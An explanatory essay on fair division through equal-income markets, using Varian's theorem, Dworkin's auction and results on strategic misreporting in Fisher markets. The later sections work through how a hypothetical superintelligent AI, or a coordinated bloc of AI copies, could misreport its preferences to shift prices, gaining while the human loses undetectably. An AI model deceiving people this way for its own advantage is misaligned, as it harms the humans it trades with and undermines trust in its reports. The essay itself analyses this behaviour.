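# Market Power in Equal-Income Markets Between Humans and AI

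## Equal incomes, clearing prices and Varian's fairness theorem

An equal-income market is a procedure for dividing a common stock of goods among participants who have equal claims to it but different tastes. Each participant receives the same budget of money that has no other use, and prices settle where the participants together want to buy exactly what is available. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or CEEI. The main argument for the procedure is a theorem that the economist Hal Varian presented in *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974). Under fairly mild conditions, nobody prefers anybody else's share, and no other division would help one participant without hurting another.

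The theorem assumes that every participant treats prices as given. This may not hold in a market where most participants are human but one is a superintelligent AI, or a large group of copies of one AI, that can work out how its purchases move prices. Whether equal incomes still produce a fair division then depends on how much the AI can gain by moving prices and who loses as a result.

### Envy and efficiency

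Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fair division, starts with a single good that everyone wants more of, for which an equal split is the obvious answer. With several goods, the equal split gives each of N participants 1/N of every good, which still treats everyone alike but ignores their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* gives the example of people who each get the same number of apples and oranges. Someone who prefers apples can swap with someone who prefers oranges, and both are better off. Nearly everyone will want to make some trade like this, so identical bundles leave nearly everyone worse off than they need to be.

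A division is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no other division of the same goods makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The equal split is usually not efficient. But efficiency alone is a very weak requirement. Giving everything to one person is efficient, because any change would take something away from that person.

The economist Duncan Foley supplied the other half of the standard, the absence of envy, in 1967. A division is envy-free if each participant finds their own bundle at least as good as every other participant's. Formally, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xₖ) for every other participant k, where xᵢ is the bundle participant i receives and uᵢ is i's utility, a number that is higher for bundles i likes better. "Envy" here means preferring another participant's bundle to one's own and doesn't imply resentment. Thomson notes that Jan Tinbergen had discussed the same test in 1953, after conversations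 with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, although the credit usually goes to Foley.

Each participant judges all the bundles by their own tastes, so nobody has to compare one participant's satisfaction with another's. This is an advantage when some participants are AIs, because nobody knows how to compare an AI's satisfaction, if it has any, with a human's.

The equal split causes no envy, because everyone gets the same bundle, but it is usually wasteful. Giving everything to one person wastes nothing but leaves everyone else envious. It isn't obvious that any division can avoid both envy and waste.

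### The Fisher market

The Fisher market, a model Irving Fisher proposed in 1891, has a fixed stock of divisible goods and a set of buyers, each with a fixed budget. The money can buy only these goods, so buyers have no reason to save any.

Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, study the version with linear utilities. A buyer in this version attaches a fixed value to each unit of each good, and the buyer's utility is the sum of those values over everything received. Prices are clearing prices if two conditions hold:

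- Every good sells out, and every buyer spends the whole budget.
- Each buyer spends money only on the goods that give that buyer the most value per unit of money.

For linear utilities the clearing prices are unique, although more than one division can sometimes fit them.

When all the budgets are equal, the clearing outcome is the CEEI. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) points out that, for a broad family of tastes, this outcome is also the division that maximises the product of the participants' utilities. The product tends to be higher when total utility is higher, but it is zero if anyone ends up with nothing, so maximising it is a compromise between efficiency and equality. The scale on which anyone measures utility doesn't affect the outcome, because multiplying one participant's values by a hundred raises the product a hundredfold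 for every possible division. An AI therefore gains nothing in this market by having, or professing, more intense desires than a human. Only the ratios between its values for the different goods affect what it receives.

Giving everyone equal money is equivalent to splitting the goods equally and letting people trade. If each of the N participants starts with 1/N of every good, then at any set of prices each starting bundle is worth 1/N of the value of the whole stock, so everyone has equal purchasing power. If everyone receives equal money instead, the combined budgets equal the value of the whole stock when the market clears, so each budget again equals 1/N of that value. Each participant can therefore afford the same bundles under both procedures. The size of the budget doesn't matter, because doubling everyone's money doubles all the prices.

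### Varian's theorem

Varian's theorem requires preferences to be strictly increasing, meaning that more of any good is always better. They must also be convex, which means roughly that a mixture of two equally liked bundles is at least as good as either. Under these conditions, an efficient and envy-free division exists, and the equal-income market produces one.

The proof uses convexity to show that clearing prices exist. Without convexity, a buyer's demand can jump at some price from one bundle to a very different one, with nothing acceptable in between, so total demand may go from above the available supply to below it without ever equaling it. Convexity rules out such gaps, and a standard fixed-point argument then guarantees a set of prices at which demand equals supply. Given these prices, the two fairness properties follow in a few lines.

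First, no participant envies another. Every bundle bought cost no more than the common budget, so each participant could have bought anyone else's bundle. Each chose the best bundle the budget allowed, and therefore finds their own at least as good as any other participant's.

Efficiency follows from the argument behind the first welfare theorem. Suppose a different division of the same stock made one participant, Ann, better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her budget at the market prices, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their full budget. If one cost less, its owner could have bought it and spent the remainder on a little more of something, which would have given them a better bundle than the one they chose, because preferences are strictly increasing. The new bundles together therefore cost more than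 the sum of the budgets. But the stock being divided is worth exactly the sum of the budgets, so no such division exists.

Equal incomes matter only for the argument about envy, since the efficiency argument holds for any budgets. Both arguments depend on the assumption that each participant buys the best bundle they can afford at prices their own choices do not affect.

Without the theorem's conditions, there may be no division that is both efficient and free of envy. Suppose there are four units of one good and two of another, and two claimants each value a bundle at the number of units of whichever good it has more of. Their tastes are identical, so avoiding envy means giving them equal utility, and the most that both can have is 2. But if one takes all four units of the first good and the other takes both units of the second, their utilities are 4 and 2, so no envy-free division is efficient.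 These claimants prefer extremes to mixtures, which violates convexity, and they also gain nothing from a little more of the good they hold less of. Thomson reports several results, the first from the same 1974 paper by Varian, that replace convexity with conditions on the set of efficient divisions.

The theorem applies only to dividing goods that already exist, which is a more serious limit for a world of humans and AI systems. Thomson writes that when the participants also produce the goods, there may be no division that is both efficient and free of envy, even under very standard assumptions, and that this difficulty arises as soon as some participants are more productive than others. A superintelligent AI would presumably be far more productive than a human at many things. The theorem is therefore best suited to a stock that nobody has to work to create, such as land or a fixed allotment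 of computing capacity.

### One AI, one human, two goods

Adsul and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. It has two buyers, each with an income of 10, and two goods, with one unit of each. Let one buyer be an AI that values the goods at 10 and 3 per unit, or (10, 3), and the other a human who values them at (3, 10).

The human and the AI have 20 to spend between them and will spend all of it on one unit of each good, so the two prices must add up to 20. At prices of 12 for good 1 and 8 for good 2, the AI gets 10/12, or about 0.83, of value per unit of money from good 1 and 3/8 from good 2. It therefore spends its 10 on good 1, which buys five-sixths of the unit. The human gets the best value from good 2 and wants 10/8, or 1.25 units, of it. Some of good 1 goes unsold and there isn't enough of good 2, so the price of good 1 must fall and the price of good 2 must rise.

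They balance at (10, 10). The AI spends its whole income on good 1 and receives the entire supply. The human does the same with good 2. Each has a utility of 10.

| Division | AI's utility | Human's utility | Free of envy? | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each | 6.5 | 6.5 | Yes | No |
| Everything to the AI | 13 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Equal-income market, honest reports | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

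Neither of them envies the other in the market outcome, since each would get a utility of only 3 from the other's bundle. No further trade would suit both. If the AI gave up a small amount of good 1, it would want more than three times as much of good 2 in return, but the human would offer less than a third as much. The product of the utilities is 100, compared with 42.25 for the equal split.

The market outcome is not the only division of these goods that is both efficient and free of envy. Suppose the AI has all of good 1 and some share t of good 2. The human then values their own bundle at 10(1 − t) and the AI's at 3 + 10t, so the human does not envy the AI until t exceeds 0.35. Every division up to that point is also efficient, because if the AI gave the human any of good 1, it would lose more than the human could make up in good 2 and still gain. At t = 0.35, the AI has a utility of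 11.05 and the human 6.5. When everyone is honest and takes prices as given, the market leads to one division in this range, which with these numbers happens to be the one where both do equally well.

### Dworkin's auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the equal-income market its best-known defence as a theory of justice in a two-part essay of 1981. According to the *Editors' Note* that later introduced Varian's assessment of that essay, Dworkin's ideal of equality of resources relies heavily on the envy-free division of Foley and Varian.

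Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who wash up without belongings on an uninhabited island rich in resources. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* recounts, they agree that a division must pass an "envy test", under which nobody "would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle". Dworkin thinks the test alone is not enough, since some divisions pass it and still look inequitable. He therefore has the survivors appoint an auctioneer, who gives each of them the same number of tokens, sorts the resources into lots and proposes a price for each lot. The survivors bid within their budgets, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

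*Dworkin on Equality*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, links auctions to equality by measuring a person's share by what everyone else gives up for it. The price of a thing depends on how much other people wanted it, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large farm can be equal shares of a society's resources if others would have given up as much for one as for the other. On this view, nobody can say what an equal share is until a market has priced the goods. The auction also fits Dworkin's distinction between ambitions and endowments. He accepts inequalities that come from people's choices about how to live, and rejects those that come from talents, handicaps and other circumstances they did not choose.

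The Internet Encyclopedia doubts that the auctioneer will ever find prices at which each lot has exactly one buyer. Suppose two survivors both want the island's only boat more than anything else their tokens could buy. Both will bid for it at any price up to their full budget, and neither can afford it above that price. Divisible goods avoid this problem because two buyers can share a good in any proportion. The Pomona notes raise another problem, which is that more than one set of prices may clear the same market, so a survivor might prefer the bundle he would have had under the other prices. This can't happen in the running example because it is a Fisher market with linear utilities, where the clearing prices are unique.

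### Equal currency for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose applying Dworkin's auction to AI. They expect AI agents to trade with one another on a large scale on behalf of their users, and consider how to design such an economy before one emerges by accident. They think an undesigned economy would favour the users with the best agents, and cite early research in which the more capable of two AI assistants tended to negotiate the better deal for its user.

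Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user the same initial amount of a virtual currency for the user's agent to spend. The agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets, high-priority slots for running tasks, and specialised tools. Ideally each bid would reflect how strongly the user wants the resource, and larger bids might need the user's approval. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, and they expect equal currency to offset some of the unfair advantage of having a more capable system.

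Their version of the test differs from the Fisher market's only in comparing each user's resources together with any unspent currency. They also discuss letting people exchange the agents' currency for ordinary money, which would give the currency a use outside the market. The argument about envy still largely holds with both changes, because leftover currency can be counted as one more good in the bundle, and everyone could still have afforded everyone else's bundle, leftovers included.

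Tomašev and colleagues are less sure about capability. They write that more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they win, and that if the competition is unfair, its result probably will be too. They also worry about people who have no agent or don't want one bidding for them. Better bidding can change an agent's share of the resources, but making better use of them may not. If an agent gets ten times as much out of every resource as before, the ratios between its values stay the same, so with linear utilities an honest market would give it the same bundle, though it would do more with it.

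The envy test applies differently depending on whether the AI bids for itself or for a user. In the running example, the AI is a claimant with its own income and its own values (10, 3), so the test covers whether the AI would swap bundles with the human as well as whether the human would swap with the AI. Varian's theorem does not establish who should hold an income, so giving one to an AI needs a separate justification. In the DeepMind proposal, the AI represents a user, who owns the income and whose tastes count. If the AI misjudges those tastes, the user may prefer someone else's bundle even though the market has cleared.

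Prices are calculated the same way whether the AI is a claimant or a representative, but the losses from unequal skill fall on different people. An AI claimant that outmanoeuvres the humans in the market gains at their expense. When a strong representative outmanoeuvres weak ones, its user gains at the expense of other users. Equal currency gives all participants the same choice of bundles at any given prices, but it does not equalise their ability to change those prices.

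## What price-taking means and when it is justified

Varian's theorem does not account for unequal ability to change prices, because it assumes that everyone takes prices as given. This assumption can describe behaviour, meaning that participants choose the best bundle they can afford as if their choices had no effect on prices. It can also be a claim about incentives, meaning that nobody would gain by behaving differently.

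Participants may treat prices as fixed even when they would gain by moving them, because they can't work out how to do so or think it would be dishonest. In an equal-income market, participants typically report their preferences to an operator, who calculates the clearing prices and gives each participant the best affordable bundle according to their report. Taking prices as given then means reporting honestly. Cole and Tao (2018) use "price-taking" this way in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, to describe participants who declare their true demands.

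Economists relied on price-taking long before they could explain why traders would have an incentive to do it. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, recalls that Abraham Wald assumed, in his work on clearing prices, that each participant believes "his own transactions do not influence the prevailing prices". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replied that such ideas about free competition were promising guesses, and that it was "scientifically unsound" to treat them as results. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, points out that each individual in a finite economy nearly always has some influence on prices, so the belief is usually false.

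### Which conclusions need whose price-taking

Varian's theorem, applied to the equal-income market, has five premises:

1. There is a fixed stock of divisible goods.
2. Every participant's preferences are strictly increasing and convex.
3. Everyone has the same budget, and the money has no other use.
4. At the final prices, the participants' bundles add up to the whole stock.
5. Each participant receives the bundle they truly like best among those the budget can buy at the final prices.

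Price-taking in the behavioural sense ensures the last premise, which can hold for some participants and fail for others. Different conclusions of the theorem require different participants to be price-takers.

| Conclusion | Whose price-taking the proof uses |
|---|---|
| Clearing prices exist | Nobody's, if the reported preferences are increasing and convex |
| Ann envies nobody | Ann's |
| Nobody envies anybody | Everyone's |
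| The division is efficient | Everyone's |

Ann still envies no one if the others misreport their preferences, because she could have afforded any of their bundles. The guarantee of efficiency, however, does depend on everyone's honesty. Its proof needs every bundle in a supposedly better division to cost at least a full budget, and a participant who has misreported may truly prefer a bundle that costs less. The division may still happen to be efficient, since the honest market outcome need not be the only efficient one.

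None of these conclusions requires the incentive claim, since they would hold if everyone were honest out of habit. The incentive claim matters because it would give a reason to expect honesty from participants who can calculate what dishonesty would get them.

### Price power, wealth, ownership and threats

*Endogenous Market Power* (Weretka, 2005) defines market power as a trader's ability to affect prices by varying demand, whether the trader is a buyer or a seller. Price power is this ability when a trader uses it to their own advantage. It is different from wealth, though the two are easy to confuse.

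Suppose an AI has a budget of 15 and two humans have 10 each, and there is one unit of each of two goods. The humans regard the goods as interchangeable, while the AI wants only the first. Both prices are 17.5. If the AI claims to want only the second good, the humans move money to the first and both prices stay at 17.5. The AI has no power over prices even though it has three-sevenths of the money. This fits Weretka's finding that a trader's price impact depends on how strongly its partners prefer mixtures to extremes. These humans have no such preference, so they absorb any change in the AI's demand without a change in price.

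A participant with an ordinary budget can also have power over prices. Under a trading-post rule, participants divide their money among the goods and receive each good in proportion to what they spent on it. *Non-Cooperative Asymptotic Oligopoly in Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities* (Ghosal and Tonin, 2014) measures a buyer's market power over a good in such a market by the buyer's share of the money bid on it. A participant who places 9 of the 12 tokens bid on an unusual good has a three-quarters share, even if thousands of others with equal budgets are bidding on other goods.

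Owning all of a good is also a source of market power, because the owner can hold some back to raise the price. In a Fisher market, nobody owns the stock and all of it goes on sale, so only buyers can have market power.

Bargaining by threats is another distinct case. *Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian* (Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin, 2014) describes a market in which a population of small traders holds four units of one good and a single large trader holds four units of another. Everyone's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts they hold. At clearing prices, each side ends up with two units of each good. But the large trader could refuse to trade unless it ends up with three units of each good and the small traders with one of each, which is worth exactly as much to them as not trading.

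A second large trader with the same goods and tastes ends this. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that in such a market every division of goods that no group can improve on by breaking away is competitive, roughly because the small traders can take their business to the other large trader. But Codognato and colleagues show that the two large traders still have power over prices. If each chooses how much to offer, knowing that the offer moves the price, the result is not competitive. Participants in an equal-income market have no goods of their own that they could threaten to withhold, but large participants can still have power over prices.

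### Hurwicz's result for small economies

In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed that misreporting is a problem outside markets too. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa 2002) states the result for two people and two goods. No rule for exchanging the goods can be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof at the same time if it has to work for a wide enough range of ordinary preferences. A rule is individually rational if it leaves nobody worse off than they started, and strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

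In the running example, the AI values the goods at (10, 3) and the human at (3, 10), so the equal split is worth 6.5 to each. Suppose an efficient rule leaves nobody worse off than the equal split and, when both report honestly, gives the AI all of good 1 and the human all of good 2, for a utility of 10 each.

Now suppose the AI claims values of (10, 12). Relative to good 2, the human still values good 1 less than the AI claims to, so an efficient division gives the AI all of good 1 before any of good 2. By the claimed values, all of good 1 is worth 10 and the equal split is worth 11, so the rule must also give the AI at least a twelfth of good 2. By the AI's true values, the two together are worth at least 10.25.

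Whatever division a rule of this kind chooses when both reports are honest, at least one party has a reason to misreport. Under any such rule, the AI can claim to value good 2 at 33 and secure almost 0.35 of it, the share at which the human is no better off than with the equal split. To remove the AI's reason to lie, the rule would have to give it nearly that much when both are honest. But the human would then be left with about 6.5 and could get more than 10 by telling the mirror-image lie.

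The equal-income market is efficient, and everyone in it can afford the equal split, so it can't be strategy-proof. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, and the prize committee also credits his 1972 paper with introducing incentive compatibility, which broadly means that it is in each participant's interest to follow a rule honestly.

Rules that do guarantee honesty generally sacrifice efficiency. Hurwicz and Walker (1990) proved in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* that a continuous strategy-proof rule, under which honesty is always best, is wasteful for typical combinations of preferences unless the participants fall into groups whose interests can't conflict. According to *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995), strategy-proof rules in exchange economies amount to trading in proportions fixed in advance. Swapping the goods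 only one for one would work well in the running example, where that is the clearing rate. But if the AI's true values were (10, 12), there would be no trade at that rate, although both sides would gain by swapping two units of good 1 for one of good 2.

### The defence from large numbers

The standard defence of price-taking is that these conflicts fade as markets grow, because one person's purchases hardly affect the price of anything that millions of people buy.

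Aumann made this idea exact. One trader among finitely many has some influence, however small, so he argued that a proper model of perfect competition needs infinitely many traders. He represented them as the points on a line from 0 to 1. Total demand is then an integral along the line, and changing the demand at a single point does not change the integral. Aumann proved that in this market the competitive divisions are exactly those that no group of traders could improve on by trading among themselves, which is false for any finite number of traders.

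Aumann's theorem is about groups that break away and doesn't directly address individuals who misreport their preferences. Hammond (1998) shows that with a continuum of traders and smooth preferences, the market rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, so Hurwicz's conflict between these properties doesn't arise.

Real markets are finite, so the practical question is how quickly the gain from manipulation shrinks. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, found that announcing one's true demand is generally not the best strategy in a finite market. The most that one participant can gain by departing from it does go to zero as the number of participants grows, provided that one of two conditions holds:

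- The market grows by replication, with each round of growth adding another copy of every original participant.
- The growing markets converge to a limiting economy at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous.

This correspondence assigns to each economy its set of clearing prices. Continuity means, roughly, that a small change in the economy can change its clearing prices only slightly.

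An example in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) shows why the condition matters. N units of one good are for sale to N buyers, who in this case pay with ordinary money. All but one of the buyers want exactly one unit each and would pay up to 1 for it. The last buyer's demand falls gradually as the price rises, and at a price of 1 this buyer also wants one unit, so the market clears there. But if the last buyer claims to want only one unit and to value it at almost nothing, the price has to drop to nearly zero for all N units to sell, and the buyer still gets one. This works however large N is, because the other buyers don't demand more when the price falls below 1, so their demand doesn't hold the price up.

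Watt also shows that if each buyer's demand responds to price at more than some minimum rate, the effect of one misreport on prices shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of buyers roughly halves it.

Cole and Tao study the Fisher market itself and bound the loss to buyers as a whole rather than one participant's gain. They let every buyer misreport strategically, which leads to a Nash equilibrium when no buyer can gain by changing only their own report. They then compare the worst such equilibrium with the outcome under honest reports. They define the market's largeness L as the sum of all budgets divided by the largest budget. With m goods, the budget-weighted geometric mean of buyers' utilities under honest reports is at most e^(m/L) times its value in the worst equilibrium. A similar bound holds for total utility when utilities are put on a suitable common scale.

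When incomes are equal, L is the number of participants. With ten goods, strategic play could reduce average utility by up to 39% if there are twenty participants, but by at most about 1% if there are a thousand.

The exponent comes from a limit on how far one buyer can lower prices. When a buyer switches from a misreport to the truth, no price rises by more than the largest budget in the market. The increases across all m goods therefore total at most m times the largest budget, while total spending is L times the largest budget.

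Both the true and the reported preferences must satisfy three conditions: doubling a bundle doubles its utility, mixtures are at least as good as extremes, and a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Linear utilities satisfy all three, but Leontief utilities do not. Leontief utilities describe someone who needs goods in fixed proportions, such as processors and memory for a computing job. In some markets with such buyers, strategic play can reduce welfare by a factor of m or more, no matter how large the market is.

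Cole and Tao's bound does not require buyers to be uncertain about each other's reports, so it still applies when one buyer can predict the others' reports perfectly. But because it limits an average, one person in a large market could lose a lot without violating it. Other bounds, which hold in markets of any size, limit how much a single manipulator can gain.

### When one participant stays large

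The large-numbers defence of price-taking assumes that every participant becomes negligible as the market grows. In Aumann's model, this means that no trader is an atom, which is a single trader who makes up a positive fraction of the market. Aumann acknowledged that this condition fails for a company like General Motors, and suggested a mixed model for such markets, with a few significant traders among a continuum of small ones.

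Suppose an AI keeps a quarter of all the purchasing power while the number of humans grows from a thousand to a million. This is not replication, because only the humans multiply, and the AI does not become negligible, because its share stays at a quarter. In Cole and Tao's formula, L stays at 4 however many humans join. With ten goods the bound is then e^2.5, or about 12, which is too weak to rule out large losses, though the actual losses may be small.

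According to Codognato and colleagues, *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets* (Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts, 1980) found that in mixed markets of this kind, the small traders always have negligible influence on prices while the large ones keep their power. Codognato and colleagues' equations give the size of the effect in a two-good market where traders offer one good in exchange for the other. If a large trader makes a share s of all the offers on its side of the market, the last unit it buys effectively costs 1/(1 − s) times the market price, because buying more raises the price of all the other units it buys. The number of small traders doesn't appear in this formula. For a trader making a quarter of the offers, the last unit effectively costs a third more than the market price. A trader who notices this will buy less than a price-taker would.

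More competitors for each good may not help either. In one of Ghosal and Tonin's examples, the number of traders bidding on a good increases without limit from one good to the next, but the richest traders bid so much more than the rest that their share of the bids never becomes negligible. There is also evidence that large traders act on their power. Weretka cites many studies of financial markets in which a fairly small number of institutional investors make up a significant part of all trade and recognise that they affect prices.

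With equal incomes, no single participant can keep a fixed share of the money, such as a quarter, as the number of participants grows, but a bloc of AI copies can if the number of copies grows along with the number of humans and the copies choose their reports together. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues show in *Noncooperative oligopoly in markets with a continuum of traders* that splitting the large traders into ever smaller ones makes the outcome competitive in the limit, even if the population of small traders stays the same. But their model assumes that each of the smaller traders makes its own decisions, which copies of one AI might not do.

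## One human and one AI: how prices are manipulated

In the running example, the AI values the goods at (10, 3), the human values them at (3, 10), and each has an income of 10. If both report honestly, each gets a utility of 10. Adsul and colleagues use this market to show that a buyer can do better by lying.

### Feigning interest in the human's favourite

Suppose the human reports honestly but the AI reports values of (5, 15), claiming that good 2 is worth three times as much as good 1. At the old prices of 10 each, both parties appear to want only good 2. Together they have enough money for two units of it, but only one exists, and good 1 has no buyer. The price of good 2 must therefore rise and that of good 1 must fall.

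The market clears at prices of 5 and 15. Good 2 then costs three times as much as good 1, so an AI with the reported values would be equally happy to buy either. The human still prefers good 2, which offers 10/15 ≈ 0.67 of value per unit of money, compared with 3/5 = 0.6 for good 1. The human therefore spends all 10 on good 2 and gets two-thirds of it. The AI spends 5 on all of good 1 and 5 on the remaining third of good 2. This bundle is worth 10 + 1 = 11 by the AI's true values. The human's utility falls to 6.67.

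The AI gains because its own demand no longer pushes up the price of the good it wants. Under honest reports it was the only buyer of good 1, which cost 10 only because the AI spent its whole income on it. By feigning demand for good 2, the AI halves the price of good 1 and raises the price of good 2, the good the human wants, by half. It then spends the money it saved on a third of good 2, which the human can no longer afford. This leaves the AI a tenth better off and the human a third worse off.

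The AI's purchases don't expose the lie, because an AI whose values really were (5, 15) would accept the same bundle. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) notes that lying about preferences is easier than lying about what one owns, because an inspector could in theory check someone's goods.

### How far the AI can go

Let r be the AI's claimed value for good 2 divided by its claimed value for good 1. If the AI reports its values truthfully, r is 0.3. Raising r up to 1 changes nothing, because prices stay equal and the AI still takes good 1 while the human takes good 2. Above 1, the price of good 2 becomes r times the price of good 1. The two prices add up to 20, so good 1 costs 20/(1 + r). The AI buys all of good 1 and spends the rest of its 10 on good 2, which gets it a share of (r − 1)/(2r) of that good. This share grows with r.

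| AI's report | Prices | AI's bundle (good 1, good 2) | AI's true utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), honest | 10, 10 | 1, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 20) | 6.67, 13.33 | 1, 0.25 | 10.75 | 7.5 |
| (5, 15) | 5, 15 | 1, 0.33 | 11 | 6.67 |
| (3, 10), the human's values | 4.62, 15.38 | 1, 0.35 | 11.05 | 6.5 |
| (10, 40) | 4.62, 15.38 | 0, 0.65 | 1.95 | 6.5 |

The AI's best strategy is to copy the human's ratio of 3 to 10. Prices are then proportional to the human's values, so each unit of money buys the human the same utility whichever good it is spent on. The human has half the money and therefore gets half of the whole stock's value to them, which is 6.5, the same as they would get from an equal split.

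If the AI claims to want good 2 even more than this, its utility drops from 11.05 to 1.95, while the human's stays at 6.5. Prices don't change, because any further rise in the price of good 2 would make the human switch to good 1. But the AI now appears to care more about good 2 than the human does, so it gets only good 2, while the human gets all of good 1 and the rest of good 2. An AI that slightly misjudges the human's tastes can end up much worse off than if it had been honest.

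At the limit, the two reports are the same, so neither party appears to mind which good it gets, and many divisions fit the prices. Adsul and colleagues assume that the market picks the division with the highest product of true utilities, which here gives the AI 11.05. A real operator would not know the true utilities, but the AI can avoid the tie by stopping slightly short of the limit. A report of (3.1, 10) still gets it 11.035.

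### The same division from incomes of 17 and 3

Honest reports would produce the division at the limit only if the AI had an income of 17 and the human had 3. The AI's bundle contains some of both goods, and an honest buyer with linear utility buys both only when they give equal value per unit of money. The prices would therefore have to be in the same ratio as the AI's true values, 10 to 3. With a total income of 20, the prices would be about 15.38 for good 1 and 4.62 for good 2. At these prices the AI's bundle costs 17 and the human's costs 3.

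By lying, the AI gets what an honest buyer would need 85% of the money to get, and in this sense the lie undoes the equality of incomes. Adsul and colleagues find that strategic reporting by two buyers generally has the same effect as a difference in their initial budgets. As Brânzei and colleagues describe, a market with unequal budgets maximises a product of utilities in which each participant's utility is weighted by their share of the money. An operator who openly gave the AI's utility nearly six times the weight of the human's would choose the same division.

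The figures of 17 and 3 overstate the lie's power. With honest reports, the AI's income could rise from 10 to 15.38, and the human's could fall to 4.62, without changing who gets what, because prices would follow incomes and each party would still buy all of its favourite good. Only the last 1.62 of the AI's extra income would buy it anything new.

Incomes also stay equal in one sense. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) studies constrained Walrasian divisions, in which each participant chooses the best bundle they can afford, as in an ordinary market, but nobody may ask for more than the entire stock of a good. The manipulated division meets this definition with equal incomes and true values. At a price of 4.62, the AI would like to buy more than two units of good 1, but there is only one, so it buys that and spends the rest of its money on good 2. The price of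 good 1 stays low because the AI conceals its unmet demand, which would push the price back up in an honest market.

### When both sides misreport

The human can also lie by copying the AI's values. If the AI reports honestly and the human claims values of (10, 3), the human gets a utility of 11.05 and the AI gets 6.5. If each claims the other's true values, the market allocates the goods based on these false reports, giving good 1 to the human and good 2 to the AI. Each then has a utility of 3, less than half of what an equal split would give.

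Mutual copying is not a Nash equilibrium, since either party could gain by reporting truthfully again. Honesty on both sides isn't one either, because each party is then the only buyer of its favourite good and can lower that good's price by reporting less interest in it. Adsul and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, every good must look attractive to at least two buyers at the final prices. With only two buyers, both must find all the goods equally good value according to their reports, so they must report the same ratios. Adsul and colleagues call such equilibria symmetric.

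Even when both submit the same report, one of them may gain by changing it. Suppose both claim values of (1, 19), which makes the prices 1 and 19. At these prices, the AI's best division gives it all of good 1 and a utility of 11.42, and leaves the human with 5.26. The human's best division gives the human all of good 1 and a utility of 7.74, and leaves the AI with 1.58. Whichever division the operator chooses, someone can gain by changing their report slightly. For example, the AI can switch to (1.1, 18.9), which breaks the tie in its favour and gives it 11.41.

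A shared report is stable when one division is the best available to both at the resulting prices. In the running example, that happens whenever the shared ratio lies between the two true ones. Both parties could report any mixture of the AI's values and the human's, and three of these mixtures are especially informative:

- Both report the human's values, (3, 10). The AI is lying, the human is honest, and they get 11.05 and 6.5.
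- Both report the halfway mixture, (6.5, 6.5). Both are lying, yet each gets 10, as they would if both were honest.
- Both report the AI's values, (10, 3). The human is lying, the AI is honest, and they get 6.5 and 11.05.

The human therefore does best in the equilibrium where both report the AI's true values, and the AI does best where both report the human's. On a graph of the two utilities, the equilibria form a bent line from (11.05, 6.5) through (10, 10) to (6.5, 11.05). Adsul and colleagues prove that with two buyers and linear utilities, the equilibria always form a line of straight pieces that bulges outwards. They also prove that every point on it is efficient, so in equilibrium, lying by both sides changes who gets more but wastes nothing.

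Efficiency is less certain outside this case. Adsul and colleagues give an example with three buyers and two goods in which the middle buyer gets a utility of 6.75 in equilibrium, but could have had 7.5 without making the other two worse off. The theorem covers only linear preferences, so two buyers with other kinds of preferences may also reach an inefficient outcome. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) cites work by Otani and Sicilian showing that equilibria can be inefficient when participants strategically choose the reports on which the market runs.

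In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) found a similar range of outcomes when two parties report utility functions to a bargaining rule that divides several goods between them. He showed that, for a broad class of rules, every constrained equal-income division for the true preferences is an equilibrium outcome. Every point on the bent line is such a division. The AI buys as much of good 1 as it can, the human buys as much of good 2 as they can, and whoever has money left spends it on the other good. Many prices are compatible with this behaviour, so there are many equilibria.

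The range can shrink if both parties always want some of everything. Kıbrıs considers participants who prefer any bundle with some of each good to any bundle that lacks one. He proves that if they report linear values in equilibrium, the outcome is a competitive division for their true preferences. When the human claims to be willing to swap the goods at a fixed rate, the AI can choose the mix it truly likes best at that rate, and vice versa. The two choices add up to the whole stock only if that rate clears the market under their true preferences.

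His proof is for bargaining rules rather than the Fisher market, but it suggests that lies on both sides could largely cancel out when tastes overlap. In the running example the lies need not cancel out, because the AI is content with none of good 2. The result also requires both sides to misreport skilfully, so it doesn't apply when the human reports honestly.

### Humanity and AI as two single parties

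Suppose all humans agree on one report, all AI systems agree on one of their own, and each side has half the money. If their tastes resemble those in the running example, the market has a range of equilibria and no rule for choosing between them. Each side wants both reports to match the other side's true values. If each insists on the outcome it prefers, both end up with 3.

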